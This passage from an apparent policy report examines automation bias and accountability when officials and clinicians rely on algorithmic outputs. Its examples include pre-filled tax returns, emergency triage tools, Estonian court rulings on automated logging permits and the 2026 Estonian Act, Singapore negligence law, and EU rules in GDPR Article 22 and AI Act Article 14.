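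Results also depend on how researchers find their respondents. Sitra's *Summary* describes an online discussion held in Finland in September 2025. Of the 6,429 participants, 59.1% belonged to a group that was cautious about AI in public services and 13.5% to a group that was positive about it. People with strong views are probably more likely to join such a discussion, so these percentages aren't estimates for Finns in general.

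A survey about AI triage in Singapore's public hospitals would mostly measure attitudes to a possible future system, since PAC+ was still a research project in January 2025. It could show whether patients would accept a risk score in principle, but not whether someone with worsening chest pain would keep waiting because a computer had rated them low-risk. The Estonian survey has the same limitation, because its respondents judged systems in the abstract and never had to decide whether to follow an output.

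### Pre-filled tax returns

Pre-filled tax returns are a better test of reliance because the taxpayer has to correct or confirm the figures, which the tax office enters from employers, banks and others. The title of the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* describes the arrangement well.

In *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?*, Fonseca and Grimshaw (2017) ran an online experiment with British taxpayers. Some filled in a blank return, while others received one that already contained figures. When those figures understated what people should have declared, people complied less than those with a blank form, and many evidently left the wrong figures uncorrected.

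Taxpayers who leave an error in their favour on a pre-filled return may be showing automation bias, or they may have noticed the error and kept quiet. Someone who sees that the form leaves out €2,000 of her income may not correct it because she would owe more tax. The form may also make dishonesty more comfortable, because she may find it easier to confirm the tax office's wrong figure than to enter a false one herself.

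An error against the taxpayer removes that motive, since nobody gains by overpaying. Suppose an experimenter gives three groups the same income documents and a different form each. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Participants who declared | Blank form | Pre-filled €2,000 too low | Pre-filled €2,000 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little income | 15% | 45% | 12% |
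| The right income | 82% | 53% | 66% |
| Too much income | 3% | 2% | 22% |

Entering a figure that is too low on the form in advance raises under-declaration by 30 percentage points compared with a blank form. Entering one that is too high raises over-declaration by 19 points, and the people who over-declare because of it must have missed the error or believed the form over their own documents. If people overlook low and high errors equally often, about 19 of the 30 points come from reliance on the form, and the other 11 come from people who noticed the error and kept the money.

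The calculation assumes that people overlook errors in their favour as often as errors against them, which is doubtful. A taxpayer who expects a refund of €500 and sees €100 will probably look for the reason, while one who sees €900 may be pleased and stop reading. Honest people would then miss more errors in their favour, and the calculation would overstate dishonesty.

Some errors against the taxpayer are also much harder to notice than a wrong number. If a school fails to report a student's fees, the deduction isn't on the form, and the student may assume that the tax office has included everything she is entitled to. This is the citizen's version of an omission error, and an experiment that only changes visible figures would miss it.

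The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. A tax office has a reason to look for undeclared income, and it may demand payment years later. It has less reason to look for unclaimed deductions, so the taxpayer may be the only person who would ever find them.

Still, confirming a tax form without checking every line can be reasonable. If the figures have been right for ten years and nothing in the taxpayer's life has changed, checking them would probably be a waste of time. Skipping the check is harder to defend in a year when she changed jobs or started freelancing, because the tax office may not know about the change.

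### The Marburg emergency patients

Patients' ratings of an AI tool are sometimes mistaken for evidence of how much they rely on it. In *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care*, Russ, Mross and colleagues (2025) tested a self-service cabin at Marburg University Hospital in Germany. An avatar asked patients about their symptoms while sensors recorded their pulse, breathing, temperature and blood oxygen. A language model then chose one of five triage levels, suggested a diagnosis and wrote a report for the staff.

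The researchers approached 25 walk-in patients whom staff had placed in the two least urgent categories, and 20 agreed to take part. Half had injured an arm or a leg. Participants spent an average of 10.6 minutes with the system, whereas Russ and colleagues put ordinary triage at about four minutes. The two times aren't directly comparable because the system took a fuller history.

In questionnaires afterwards, the patients rated the developers' intentions at 4.40 on a scale from 1 to 5, the system's understandability at 4.12 and their general trust in it at 3.92. They rated its reliability and competence lower, at 3.62, which is between "neutral" and "somewhat agree". At least 80% gave the most positive answer when asked about safety, ease of use, satisfaction and willingness to recommend the system, but two of the 20 would not recommend it.

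None of this shows over-reliance. Russ and colleagues did not assess whether the system's triage levels or diagnoses were correct, so nobody knows which outputs patients should have doubted. The patients also had no decisions to make based on the output. The hospital treated them according to its usual procedures, so they could rate the system highly without being harmed if it was wrong.

The ratings are probably inflated. Five patients declined because they weren't interested, and those who agreed may have been more open to new technology. They also knew that staff had already judged their condition non-urgent. Someone with chest pain might feel differently about talking to an avatar for ten minutes, although the system would stop the conversation and alert staff if it detected signs of an emergency.

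In a more controlled study, *Assessing Patient Trust in Automation in Health Care Systems* (Nare and Jurewicz, 2024), participants played patients in a simulated emergency department. They entered invented symptoms into a tool that rated their heart risk as high, medium or low, then rated their trust from 1 to 10 under different levels of automation. These ratings can show which level of automation people say they trust, but not whether they would stay, leave or call a nurse.

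Researchers could measure reliance by giving participants a wrong low-risk result along with symptoms that clearly contradict it, then recording whether they ask for help. They would need to compare these participants with a second group given the same symptoms but no result. Wrong AI advice misled laypeople much more than physicians in the study that Columbia's informatics department summarised, which is some reason for concern. But those laypeople were diagnosing written cases, and a patient can also feel their own pain.

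### Do people contest automated decisions?

People who rely too much on government algorithms would probably seldom contest the algorithms' decisions. But a low appeal rate doesn't prove overreliance, because people may have other reasons not to appeal. For example, the US inspector general's 2018 report on Medicare Advantage found that patients and their doctors appealed only about 1% of denials, although 75% of the appeals succeeded. These figures cover all denials, not just automated ones.

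Of every 10,000 denials, people appealed about 100 and won about 75. If even one in ten of the other 9,900 was wrong, 990 wrong denials went unchallenged. Trust in insurers probably doesn't explain why patients left 99% of denials unappealed.

Cost is a more likely reason. Someone who cares only about the money should appeal when

(chance of winning) × (amount at stake) > (cost of appealing).

If a tax office wrongly refuses a deduction worth €60 and the taxpayer has a 75% chance of winning an appeal, appealing is worth €45 to her on average. She may reasonably decide that €45 doesn't justify an afternoon of paperwork, even though she is fairly sure the computer is wrong. Low appeal rates for small sums are therefore particularly poor evidence that citizens trust the algorithm.

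Another reason is ignorance. Anne Kaun, a researcher on the three-country survey, told the science news service idw that people were generally unaware of their rights over the data they contribute to automated decisions. Someone who doesn't know that software made the decision, or where to object, can't meaningfully choose to trust it. Nyman-Metcalf notes that Estonia's unemployment insurance fund tells people in its automated decisions how to contest them. A low appeal rate there would be somewhat better evidence of satisfaction than at an agency that doesn't give this information.

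In Estonian court cases about forestry, claimants argued that the Environmental Agency had no legal basis for using AI and that AI couldn't exercise discretion. The agency replied that it had used semi-automatic processing with criteria set by officials, who also checked the results. The court accepted that the claimants' rights were protected, because unclear cases could move to a full procedure with human involvement. These claimants didn't defer to the system, but people who sue aren't typical citizens.

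People also complain in large numbers when the harm is obvious. Revenue NSW, the tax and fines agency of the Australian state of New South Wales, can take unpaid debts directly from people's bank accounts. Smith and colleagues report that it made 6,905 such orders in 2010 and 1.6 million in 2018, after automating the process. The software did not account for whether a debtor was vulnerable, and complaints surged. An ombudsman's inquiry then found that fully automating the process, without human judgement, was unlawful.

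Even this surge doesn't show that debtors had become more sceptical, because there were also more than 200 times as many orders. An agency that wants to use complaints as evidence needs to count them per thousand decisions. It should also group decisions by the size of the loss, since people are much less likely to overlook an empty bank account than a missing deduction.

In a fairer test of trust, an agency could take similar cases, some decided by software and others by officials, and truthfully tell people which had decided theirs. If people appealed the software's decisions less often, that would suggest they were deferring to the software. Offering a random half of them free help with the paperwork would show how much the burden of paperwork discouraged appeals.

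### Should hospitals tell patients that AI took part in triage?

The main argument for telling patients is that they have information the system lacks. SERP, the risk score in Singapore's PAC+, counts a history of cancer but not pain or sudden weakness. A patient who knew this could point out that her record wrongly listed a tumour, or that the score didn't count her worst symptom. Danilov argues more generally that people need to understand automated decisions and be able to influence them, for example by explaining their own case.

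Respect for patients is another reason to tell them about the software. Their place in the queue can affect their health, and many would want to know how the hospital decided it. If they learned about the software only after something went wrong, they might reasonably feel that the hospital had concealed it. The Marburg patients knew they were talking to a machine, but they also wanted clearer explanations of the suspected diagnosis and the reasoning behind it.

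Some evidence suggests that openness makes automated decisions more acceptable. *Algorithmic governance* (2025), an experiment on child protection in a Nordic country, found that decisions seemed more legitimate when the algorithm was transparent and when a person had discretion. The effects were larger for administrators than for citizens. But greater acceptance doesn't prove that disclosure protects patients. If a hospital tells patients that a nurse makes the final decision, they may be less wary even if the nurse nearly always follows the algorithm's score.

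The best argument against disclosure is that it could create automation bias in patients. A woman whose headache is getting worse might go back to the desk if she thinks a busy nurse has misjudged her. If she hears that a computer has analysed her data and found a low risk, she might sit down again. Other patients might distrust the computer so much that they refuse a sensible category or leave before a doctor sees them.

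Disclosure also takes time, and a patient who is confused or in severe pain can make little use of it. Critics could add that hospitals don't usually explain every other scoring system they use. Disclosing only AI may make a simple points table like SERP seem more powerful or more dangerous than it is.

These objections apply more to telling patients their score than to telling them that a score exists. A score of 23 means nothing to someone who doesn't know the scale, and "low risk" is easy to misunderstand when it refers to death within 30 days. A hospital could instead explain briefly that software helps to set priorities, that it doesn't take every symptom into account, and that patients should tell a nurse at once if they feel worse, which is useful advice whatever they think of AI.

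A hospital could test whether such a notice works by displaying it in randomly chosen weeks and counting how often patients correct their records or report new symptoms, how often this changes their category, and how many leave without treatment. A satisfaction survey wouldn't show whether the notice works. The hospital should look especially at patients whom the score had wrongly rated low, because believing it could harm them most.

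## Who answers for a decision based on a wrong output?

In law, the public body usually answers for a decision based on a wrong output, whether or not an official took part. Estonian courts have applied this rule to automated decisions. In Singapore, a patient could sue the hospital or the clinician for negligence, but no reported judgment there seems to concern a clinician who followed or rejected AI advice. Accountability also includes explaining how the official reached the decision, which an authority may be unable to do even after losing in court.

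### How over-reliance weakens accountability

Suppose a tax official refuses a builder's VAT refund because software flagged the claim, although the file contains a valid invoice. Relying too heavily on the software weakens every part of accountability: her explanation of the refusal, a court's ability to question it, and the consequences for a wrong decision.

The official struggles to explain the refusal because she never had a reason of her own. She opened the file because it was flagged, but a flag isn't a legal ground for keeping the builder's money. If he asks for grounds, she may look through the file again, notice a late signature and sincerely give that as her reason. The professional pilots in Mosier's study remembered cues that had not been there, so an honest official could also give an untrue explanation.

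The court can then check whether the signature was late, but that had nothing to do with the refusal. To examine the real cause, it would need to know what the official saw on her screen, what else she opened and which data produced the flag. If the agency kept no record of these, the court can still annul the refusal for lack of a good reason, but it can't determine whether the official deferred to the software.

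Secrecy can make an output impossible to check. Houston's school district used a private company's formula to score its teachers, and the company treated the formula as a trade secret. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. The district later settled.

The wrong person may face the consequences. An agency might reprimand an official for following a tool that her managers had told her to trust, when they had given her four minutes to check its output. Or nobody may face consequences, because the managers say the official made the decision, the official says she relied on the software, and the supplier says its software only gave advice.

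Madalina Busuioc, who co-wrote the paper on the Dutch school-board experiments, develops this analysis in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A forum always knows less than the agency it questions, but she argues that when the agency uses algorithms, it may not understand its own system either. It may depend on a supplier for basic information, and even with the code, it may not be able to tell why the system flagged a particular person. She doubts that having a person make the decision solves this, because automation bias can turn that person's review into a formality. For high-stakes public decisions, she prefers models simple enough for people to interpret.

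A simple tool would be considerably easier for a forum to question. A judge could work through the points table for SERP, Singapore's emergency risk score, and see that it ignores a patient's sudden weakness. But simplicity would not stop a busy nurse from following the score or produce a record of what she thought, so it does little to address how officials use the tool.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

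In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This happens when the operator remains responsible although much of the control has moved elsewhere.

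One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the command to close. Operators who trusted the panel misunderstood what was happening, and early accounts emphasised their mistakes. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots then mishandled the aircraft. Elish argues that the focus on the pilots' errors drew attention away from the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in a crisis.

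Her argument rests on a few selected accidents, so it shows how blame can shift but not how often. It also applies only where the person had little control. The temporary workers who suspended British child benefit payments would be good candidates for a moral crumple zone if HMRC had disciplined them, because managers had removed the payroll check and the workers weren't trained to do it. The term fits poorly for the Indian customs official who cited non-existent judgments, because he could have looked them up, and blaming him for not doing so seems fair.

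Under Robodebt, hardly any official checked the formula's result before a debt notice went out, so there was no junior decision-maker to blame. Responsibility was spread among ministers, departments and lawyers, and it took a royal commission to reconstruct who had known what. If an agency removes the human reviewer, no reviewer can be blamed for the system's errors, but people who receive wrong decisions have nobody to question.

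### Whom people blame in experiments

If people blame officials more for overriding a tool than for following it, officials have a reason to defer even when they doubt the tool. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024), the best test involving public decisions, found no general pattern of this kind. In two survey experiments on three representative US samples, participants read about a judge who agreed or disagreed with an algorithm's advice and whose decision turned out badly. Participants did not blame the judge less for agreeing with the algorithm or more for disagreeing with it. The effect of advice on blame also did not differ significantly between algorithms and other sources.

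Participants who generally trusted elites blamed the judge more for disagreeing with the algorithm, while those who thought the judge was handing over responsibility blamed the judge more for agreeing with it. An official who follows the tool may therefore still be blamed, depending on who evaluates the decision.

Medical experiments have found clearer differences. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Accepting a recommendation for standard care reduced the doctor's risk of liability, but rejecting a recommendation for unusual care and giving standard care instead offered no similar protection.

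In a later experiment, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed (*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*). The radiologist had made the same mistake in every version, but the share of participants who sided with the patient varied:

| What participants learned about AI | Sided with the patient |
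|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed and the radiologist disagreed | 73% |

Participants judged the radiologist much more harshly for overriding a correct AI warning. When the radiologist and the AI were both wrong, they judged the radiologist about as harshly as when no AI was used. A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has good reason to accept the AI's warnings. Many of these would be false alarms, but patients seldom sue over an unnecessary second scan. Participants were less harsh when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms, which suggests that courts should hear about a tool's error rate as well as its output in the case.

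Experiments on cars offer some support for Elish. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) examines how people assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which a person and a machine shared control. Participants mostly blamed whichever one made an error, but they blamed the person more than the machine when both did. Although a crash is far more vivid than a refused refund, a driver who fails to correct a car's mistake resembles an official who fails to correct a wrong flag.

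Even a modest difference in blame can matter. An official who wanted only to avoid blame would follow a flag whenever

An official who wants to avoid blame has reason to follow a system's flag when overriding it carries more expected blame. This is the case when the chance that the flag is wrong, multiplied by the blame for following a wrong flag, is less than the chance that the flag is right, multiplied by the blame for overriding a right flag.

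In the invented tax office with 10,000 claims, only about a quarter of flags were right. If both mistakes brought equal blame, an official who knew nothing else about a claim would override its flag. But if managers blamed her four times as much for paying a false claim as for refusing an honest one, her expected blame would be 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for following a flag and 0.25 × 4 = 1 for overriding it. She would therefore follow flags that are wrong about three times in four. She already understands the software's error rate, so training her to be more sceptical of computers would not change her decision.

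There is very little field evidence on whether officials behave like this. The closest is Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), which uses bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others with nearly the same risk. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by about 40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks this was because judges who followed the recommendation could expect less criticism if the defendant then committed a violent crime. The result fits that explanation well, but she observed decisions, not blame, so judges may also have found the recommendation persuasive. No comparable study seems to have followed tax officials or triage nurses to see whom their employers discipline.

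### The Estonian logging permits

Estonian landowners must notify the Environmental Board before felling trees, and the board's registration of the notice works as a permit. Ivo Pilving, who chairs the administrative law chamber of Estonia's Supreme Court, writes in *Requirements for electronic procedures in the recent case law* that the board used an automated "expert system" to handle tens of thousands of these notices a year, some within seconds of receiving them.

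The leading case concerned land in Pärnu County's green network, natural areas that planners designate for protection. The Climate Litigation Database's *Päraküla selts MTÜ vs. Environmental Board* records that the board registered ten notices in May 2021. A local environmental association, Päraküla selts, challenged them. The municipality had not specified how to protect this part of the network. This left the board with broad discretion to decide what protection the land needed, but nobody had programmed the system to consider that question.

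On September 28, 2023, the Supreme Court ruled that the permits were unlawful. According to Pilving's summary of the ruling, an automated decision is an administrative act like any other, so the ordinary principles of administrative procedure apply. The authority must use correct and current data and consider the relevant circumstances. It may automate standard decisions even when they involve discretion, but an official must decide complex or unusual cases.

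This case did not involve automation bias, because no official had followed a wrong output. The ruling is still relevant to over-reliance, because the court judged the permit by what the authority should have considered. If an official had approved the system's proposal without looking at the planning map, the permit would have had the same defect. The authority could not have defended it by saying that a person had clicked to approve it, or that the software had made the mistake.

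The Tallinn Administrative Court had taken a similar view of responsibility in July 2023, in a case about assigning pupils to schools. According to Nyman-Metcalf, the court reasoned that somebody orders an IT system and sets its parameters, and that if those parameters rest on wrong facts or break the law, the result will be wrong and the authority must correct it. Authorities had helped to establish this principle themselves. When claimants challenged the legality of automated decisions, the authorities replied that software was only a means of exercising state power and not a separate institution. That argument is a good defence of automation, but it also makes the authorities responsible for the software's mistakes.

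The administrative court had earlier said that unclear forestry cases could move to a full procedure with an official. The Päraküla ruling showed that this protection works only if the system can detect that a case is unclear. In Päraküla it could not, because it had no instructions about the feature that made the land unusual.

The ruling had a limited effect on other permits. The Supreme Court said its decision gave no grounds for a general suspension of logging permits in the green network, according to ERR News' *Estonia's top court*. Ten weeks after the ruling, in Keskkonnaamet's *Teade* (2023), the Environmental Board told the Tallinn Administrative Court that it accepted the complaints in a group of eleven other cases, to the extent that they concerned automatically confirmed notices. It had offered the complainants a compromise, but they had not replied. These concessions addressed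 permits that someone had already challenged, and did not establish how many of the tens of thousands of others had left out something important.

People can challenge a permit only if they know about it. *Raielubade andmise vaidlused kohtupraktikas 2024. aastal*, Vaarmari and Palts's review of later logging cases, explains that the ruling also required the board to inform the wider public before registering a notice, at least when the felling could endanger the environment. This matters especially when a decision benefits the person who receives it. The landowner has no reason to complain about a wrongly granted permit, so the forum hears about it only if a neighbour or an association finds out in time.

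Software can also prevent a case from reaching a forum by never issuing a decision. Pilving describes a man named Tammer who tried to renew his weapons permit through a police website. The site would not accept his application without a psychiatrist's certificate, which he couldn't get in time because of long waits. By law, the police should have accepted the application and given him a deadline to complete it. The Supreme Court excused his late application, but most of the judges did not consider the website's design unlawful. A dissenting opinion argued that such portals should accept incomplete applications and help people correct them. The dissent has the better argument on accountability, because a blocked form may leave the police with no record of how many people gave up, while an official who turned Tammer away would at least have known about it.

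### Estonia's 2026 Act on automated procedure

Until 2026, Estonia had no general law on automated decisions, only permissions in the laws for particular fields. An earlier bill lapsed when parliament's term ended. The government's February 2026 draft would amend the Administrative Procedure Act and the Public Information Act, and require authorities to publish how their automated systems work. It would take effect in January 2027.

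Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, passed the bill by 46 votes to 7, with 2 abstentions, according to its website. The vote took place on June 17, 2026, the date that *The Riigikogu adopted legislative amendments setting new rules for environmental claims* (Estonian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, 2026) gives for another Act passed at the same sitting. According to parliament's summary, people should learn why an automated procedure led to a decision about them and how they can challenge it.

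The main dispute was about discretion. *Arvamus Haldusmenetluse seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnoule*, an opinion by university academics on the draft, argued that the bill would affect fundamental rights in ways that the government's explanation had not examined closely enough. According to minutes from the Riigikogu (2026), its constitutional committee settled the question on June 4. At that point, the bill required an authority to have specific permission in another law to automate a decision involving discretion or an undefined legal concept, such as "good reason". The justice ministry considered this too restrictive, because such concepts are open to interpretation and could block automation even where it would work. The committee kept the restriction only for discretion.

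The opposition party Isamaa wanted to forbid automation in both situations, and lost by six votes to one. A ban would not guarantee that anyone considered the land, though its appeal is clear after Päraküla, where software exercised discretion without doing so. If two officials each worked 1,600 hours a year and shared 40,000 logging notices, they would have less than five minutes per notice. They might approve whatever the system proposed, and automation bias would then replace the automated decision. Requiring a specific law at least makes parliament discuss each kind of decision first, although it doesn't ensure that the programmers will include every relevant circumstance.

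The committee also argued about electronic stamps, which prove that a document came from a particular authority and that nobody has altered it since. The ministry explained that many decisions now start as data. A motor vehicle tax decision, for example, is valid once it appears in the database, and the system creates and stamps a document only when somebody downloads it. The chair pointed out that the stamp may therefore show a later time than the decision, which could cause confusion if the law has changed in between. The ministry replied that every decision must include its date anyway and that falsifying the date is a crime.

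At the Supreme Court's request, the committee made the stamp compulsory except where the authority may announce the decision informally. A court can't test a decision unless it knows exactly what the decision was and when the authority made it. If the decision relied on a risk score, the court also needs to know what the score was at the time. If a tax official acted on a score in March and by June the database shows only a recalculated one, nobody can tell whether she followed the software or overrode it.

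The Act gives people a right to contact a human being who acts for the authority, and a right to be heard. These rights are useful, but complainants get no real review if the official only reads them the software's reasons and upholds the decision without opening the file.

The Act's definition leaves a larger gap because it covers only decisions made automatically "without direct human intervention". When the tax board's model flags a VAT claim and an official refuses it, a human has intervened, so the new duties seem not to apply, even if the official accepts every flag she sees. The ordinary duties to investigate and give reasons still apply. But the public will learn less about systems that advise officials, where automation bias occurs, than about systems that replace them.

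At the same sitting, parliament approved a rise in fees for appeals to administrative courts, which will triple on average. The government wanted to cover more of the courts' costs and discourage hopeless or malicious cases, and people with little money can still get help. Even so, higher fees will discourage some well-founded challenges to small decisions. An authority could then lose fewer cases even if it made just as many mistakes.

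### Singapore's hospitals and the law of negligence

Singapore has no comparable law on automated public decisions, and its public hospitals would mostly answer for a clinician's use of AI under ordinary negligence law. The Ministry of Health's *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Guidelines* (2021), written with the country's medical device regulator and public health IT agency, recommend good practice to companies that develop AI and hospitals that use it. They don't settle who pays when a patient is harmed.

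Government-owned companies run Singapore's public hospitals, so an injured patient would normally sue the hospital company and not the state. As an employer, the company is liable for its employees' negligence at work. The patient can also sue the clinician personally. Separately, the Singapore Medical Council can discipline doctors, and the Singapore Nursing Board can discipline nurses. The hospital might also be negligent itself if it chose an unsuitable tool, set it up wrongly or didn't train its staff. As a licence holder under the Healthcare Services Act 2020, it also answers to the ministry.

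For diagnosis and treatment, courts ask whether a responsible body of fellow professionals would support what the clinician did, and whether that view is logical. The Court of Appeal confirmed this test in *Hii Chii Kok v Ooi Peng Jin London Lucien* (2017). Section 37 of the Civil Law Act, in force since July 2022, sets a separate test for advice to patients. It also relies on the opinion of fellow professionals, but they must have considered what information the patient would reasonably need to make an informed decision. A court might have to decide whether that information includes the fact that a recommendation came from AI.

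The test would work differently depending on whether the clinician followed or rejected the advice. Suppose a hospital adopted PAC+, and a nurse followed its suggestion to move a 55-year-old man with sudden weakness on one side down the queue. The hospital would need nurses or doctors to testify that this was reasonable. Even if it found some, a court might reject their view as illogical, because the score doesn't count his weakness. Relying on the computer's suggestion would be a weak defence, though it would be stronger if the patient's symptoms had been vague and nothing in his record had contradicted the score.

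A doctor who rejects advice that turns out to be right can defend herself in the same way. The doctors interviewed at Tan Tock Seng Hospital disagreed about whether to follow the AI's antibiotic recommendation. If that division is typical, a doctor could probably find respectable colleagues to support either choice. This may change as AI improves and becomes routine. Once most doctors consult a tool and usually follow it, a doctor who departs from it will find her decision harder to defend, and the law itself could then encourage doctors to defer to the tool.

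The patient must also prove that the mistake probably caused the harm. Suppose faster treatment would have prevented disability in 40 of every 100 stroke patients like the man in the example. He can't show that he was more likely than not one of the 40, so he might receive nothing for his disability even if the nurse was plainly negligent. If 100 such patients sued, all of them could lose, even though the delays had disabled 40 of them. The number of lawsuits a hospital loses is therefore a very poor measure of how many errors it makes.

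No reported Singapore judgment appears to have applied these rules to a clinician who used AI. The closest case is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a cryptocurrency dispute in which trading programs had agreed deals at about 250 times the market price. The Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge mattered when no human had agreed to the individual deals, and it looked at what the programmer knew. That resembles the Estonian focus on whoever sets the parameters. But the case is a weak guide to a hospital where software advises and a nurse decides, because it was about contracts and simple programs that always gave the same output for the same input.

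### What liability leaves hidden

The two countries hold public bodies responsible in different ways, partly because one set of cases concerns official decisions and the other concerns medical care.

| | Estonian authority | Singaporean public hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The authority | The hospital, and possibly the clinician |
| Main forum | Administrative court | Civil court |
| What the claimant must show | The decision was unlawful | Negligence that caused harm |
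| Usual remedy | The court annuls the decision | Compensation |
| Have courts tested it with automation? | Yes | Apparently not for clinical AI |

Estonia's approach is better at preventing a moral crumple zone. A claimant can win without proving that any individual was careless, so the authority gains little by blaming a junior official. The authority also has to defend the parameters it chose. In Singapore, the hospital usually pays, but the case still depends on whether a particular clinician behaved reasonably. This gives clinicians a personal reason to check advice, but possibly also a reason to follow it if they think colleagues would find that easier to defend.

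Neither approach reveals how often staff defer. A court sees only the cases that people bring, and it can usually decide them without finding out whether an official trusted the software, was in a hurry or misread the file. The number of cases an authority loses depends on several things at once:

lost cases = (wrong outputs) × (share that officials follow) × (share that people challenge) × (share of challenges that succeed).

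Suppose the software at two tax offices produces 200 wrong flags a year at each. Officials at the first office follow 60% of them and make 120 wrongful refusals. If people challenge 10% of those refusals and half of the challenges succeed, the office loses six cases. Officials at the second office follow only 20% of the wrong flags and make 40 wrongful refusals. If people challenge 30% of those and half of the challenges succeed, that office also loses six cases, even though it made a third as many wrongful refusals.

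## Which safeguards reduce over-reliance?

The best-supported safeguard is to have people record their own judgement before they see automated advice, although this has failed in at least one setting. Lawmakers more often require human review, but this alone does little because the reviewer may also follow an incorrect output.

### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the person has explicitly agreed to it, or a law authorises it with suitable protections. The last exception lets governments automate routine tax decisions.

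The word "solely" is the weak point, because an agency could have an official click to confirm every output and then argue that the decision was no longer solely automated. Green (2022) warns in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such rules may encourage this kind of superficial review. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent it by requiring oversight to be more than a "token gesture".

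The Court of Justice of the EU closed a related gap on December 7, 2023, by ruling that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a woman was to repay her debts, and a lender that received the score refused her a loan. When she asked about the score, SCHUFA explained its general method but kept the details secret, and argued that lenders made the decisions. Without the ruling, she could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision and the lender wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

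The ruling makes it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on the decision. It is not a test for automation bias, because it concerns how much a score influences a decision and not whether that influence is justified.

The ruling also has limits in tax work. The GDPR protects individuals, so a self-employed builder could rely on it but a company claiming a VAT refund could not. It is also less certain how the ruling applies to a tax board that scores claims for its own officials, because SCHUFA supplied its score to a separate organisation.

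The European Commission has proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a plan to simplify the EU's digital laws. Estonia's government wants the article to remain a clearly worded right, according to Riigikantselei's *Eesti seisukohad EL digivaldkonna lihtsustamise koondpaketi kohta (Omnibus VII)* (2026), a letter from the Government Office to parliament. It also wants people to keep the right to contact a person, give their views and challenge the decision. Like Estonia's own Act on automated procedure, these rights would help people after a decision but would not lead the first official to check more carefully.

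### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act deals with the official who uses the system. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, says that overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware that they may rely on it automatically or too much, which the article calls "automation bias";
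- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system safely.

The organisation using the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These conditions are sensible, but an official who is well aware of automation bias may still have too little time to check a file properly. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias.

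Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes emergency triage systems for patients. Tax authorities' systems can fall outside the list because of Recital 59, an explanatory passage under which systems intended specifically for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this to compliance checks that aren't punitive. A model that selects VAT refund claims for an ordinary check would therefore probably not be subject to Article 14. It could be high-risk if an authority also used it to profile people in criminal investigations.

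The same draft classifies a system that flags possible fraud in sickness benefit applications as high-risk because a flag can delay or suspend a payment, even though a human case handler decides whether there was fraud. A flag on a VAT refund can do that too, and a small firm may need the refund to pay its staff. The Act gives benefit claimants more protection because they tend to be vulnerable and to depend on the money. That is a good reason to protect them, but it doesn't make tax officials less likely to follow wrong flags.

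Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on the kind of decision it supports, not on which office makes it. The Dutch tax administration's childcare benefit model would probably count as high-risk today because it helped decide who received a family benefit.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems, which had been due to apply from August 2, 2026.

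| System | High-risk? | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage tool that is not a medical device | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Emergency triage tool covered by the Act's rules for medical devices | Yes | August 2, 2028 |
| Tool that flags benefit claims for fraud checks | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Tool that selects VAT refunds for administrative checks | Not as law enforcement | Article 14 probably doesn't apply |

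High-risk systems in use before these dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, in any case. A public body that introduced a system in 2027 could therefore use it for about three years before the oversight rules applied. These rules don't cover Singapore's hospitals, which are outside the EU.

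### Ben Green's argument against relying on review

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised that staff could use their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without precisely defining "meaningful".

Green first argues that people can't reliably spot algorithmic errors. Governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green thinks checking a prediction is harder than making one unaided. In one of his examples, London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In several American courts, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which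 raised detention rates.

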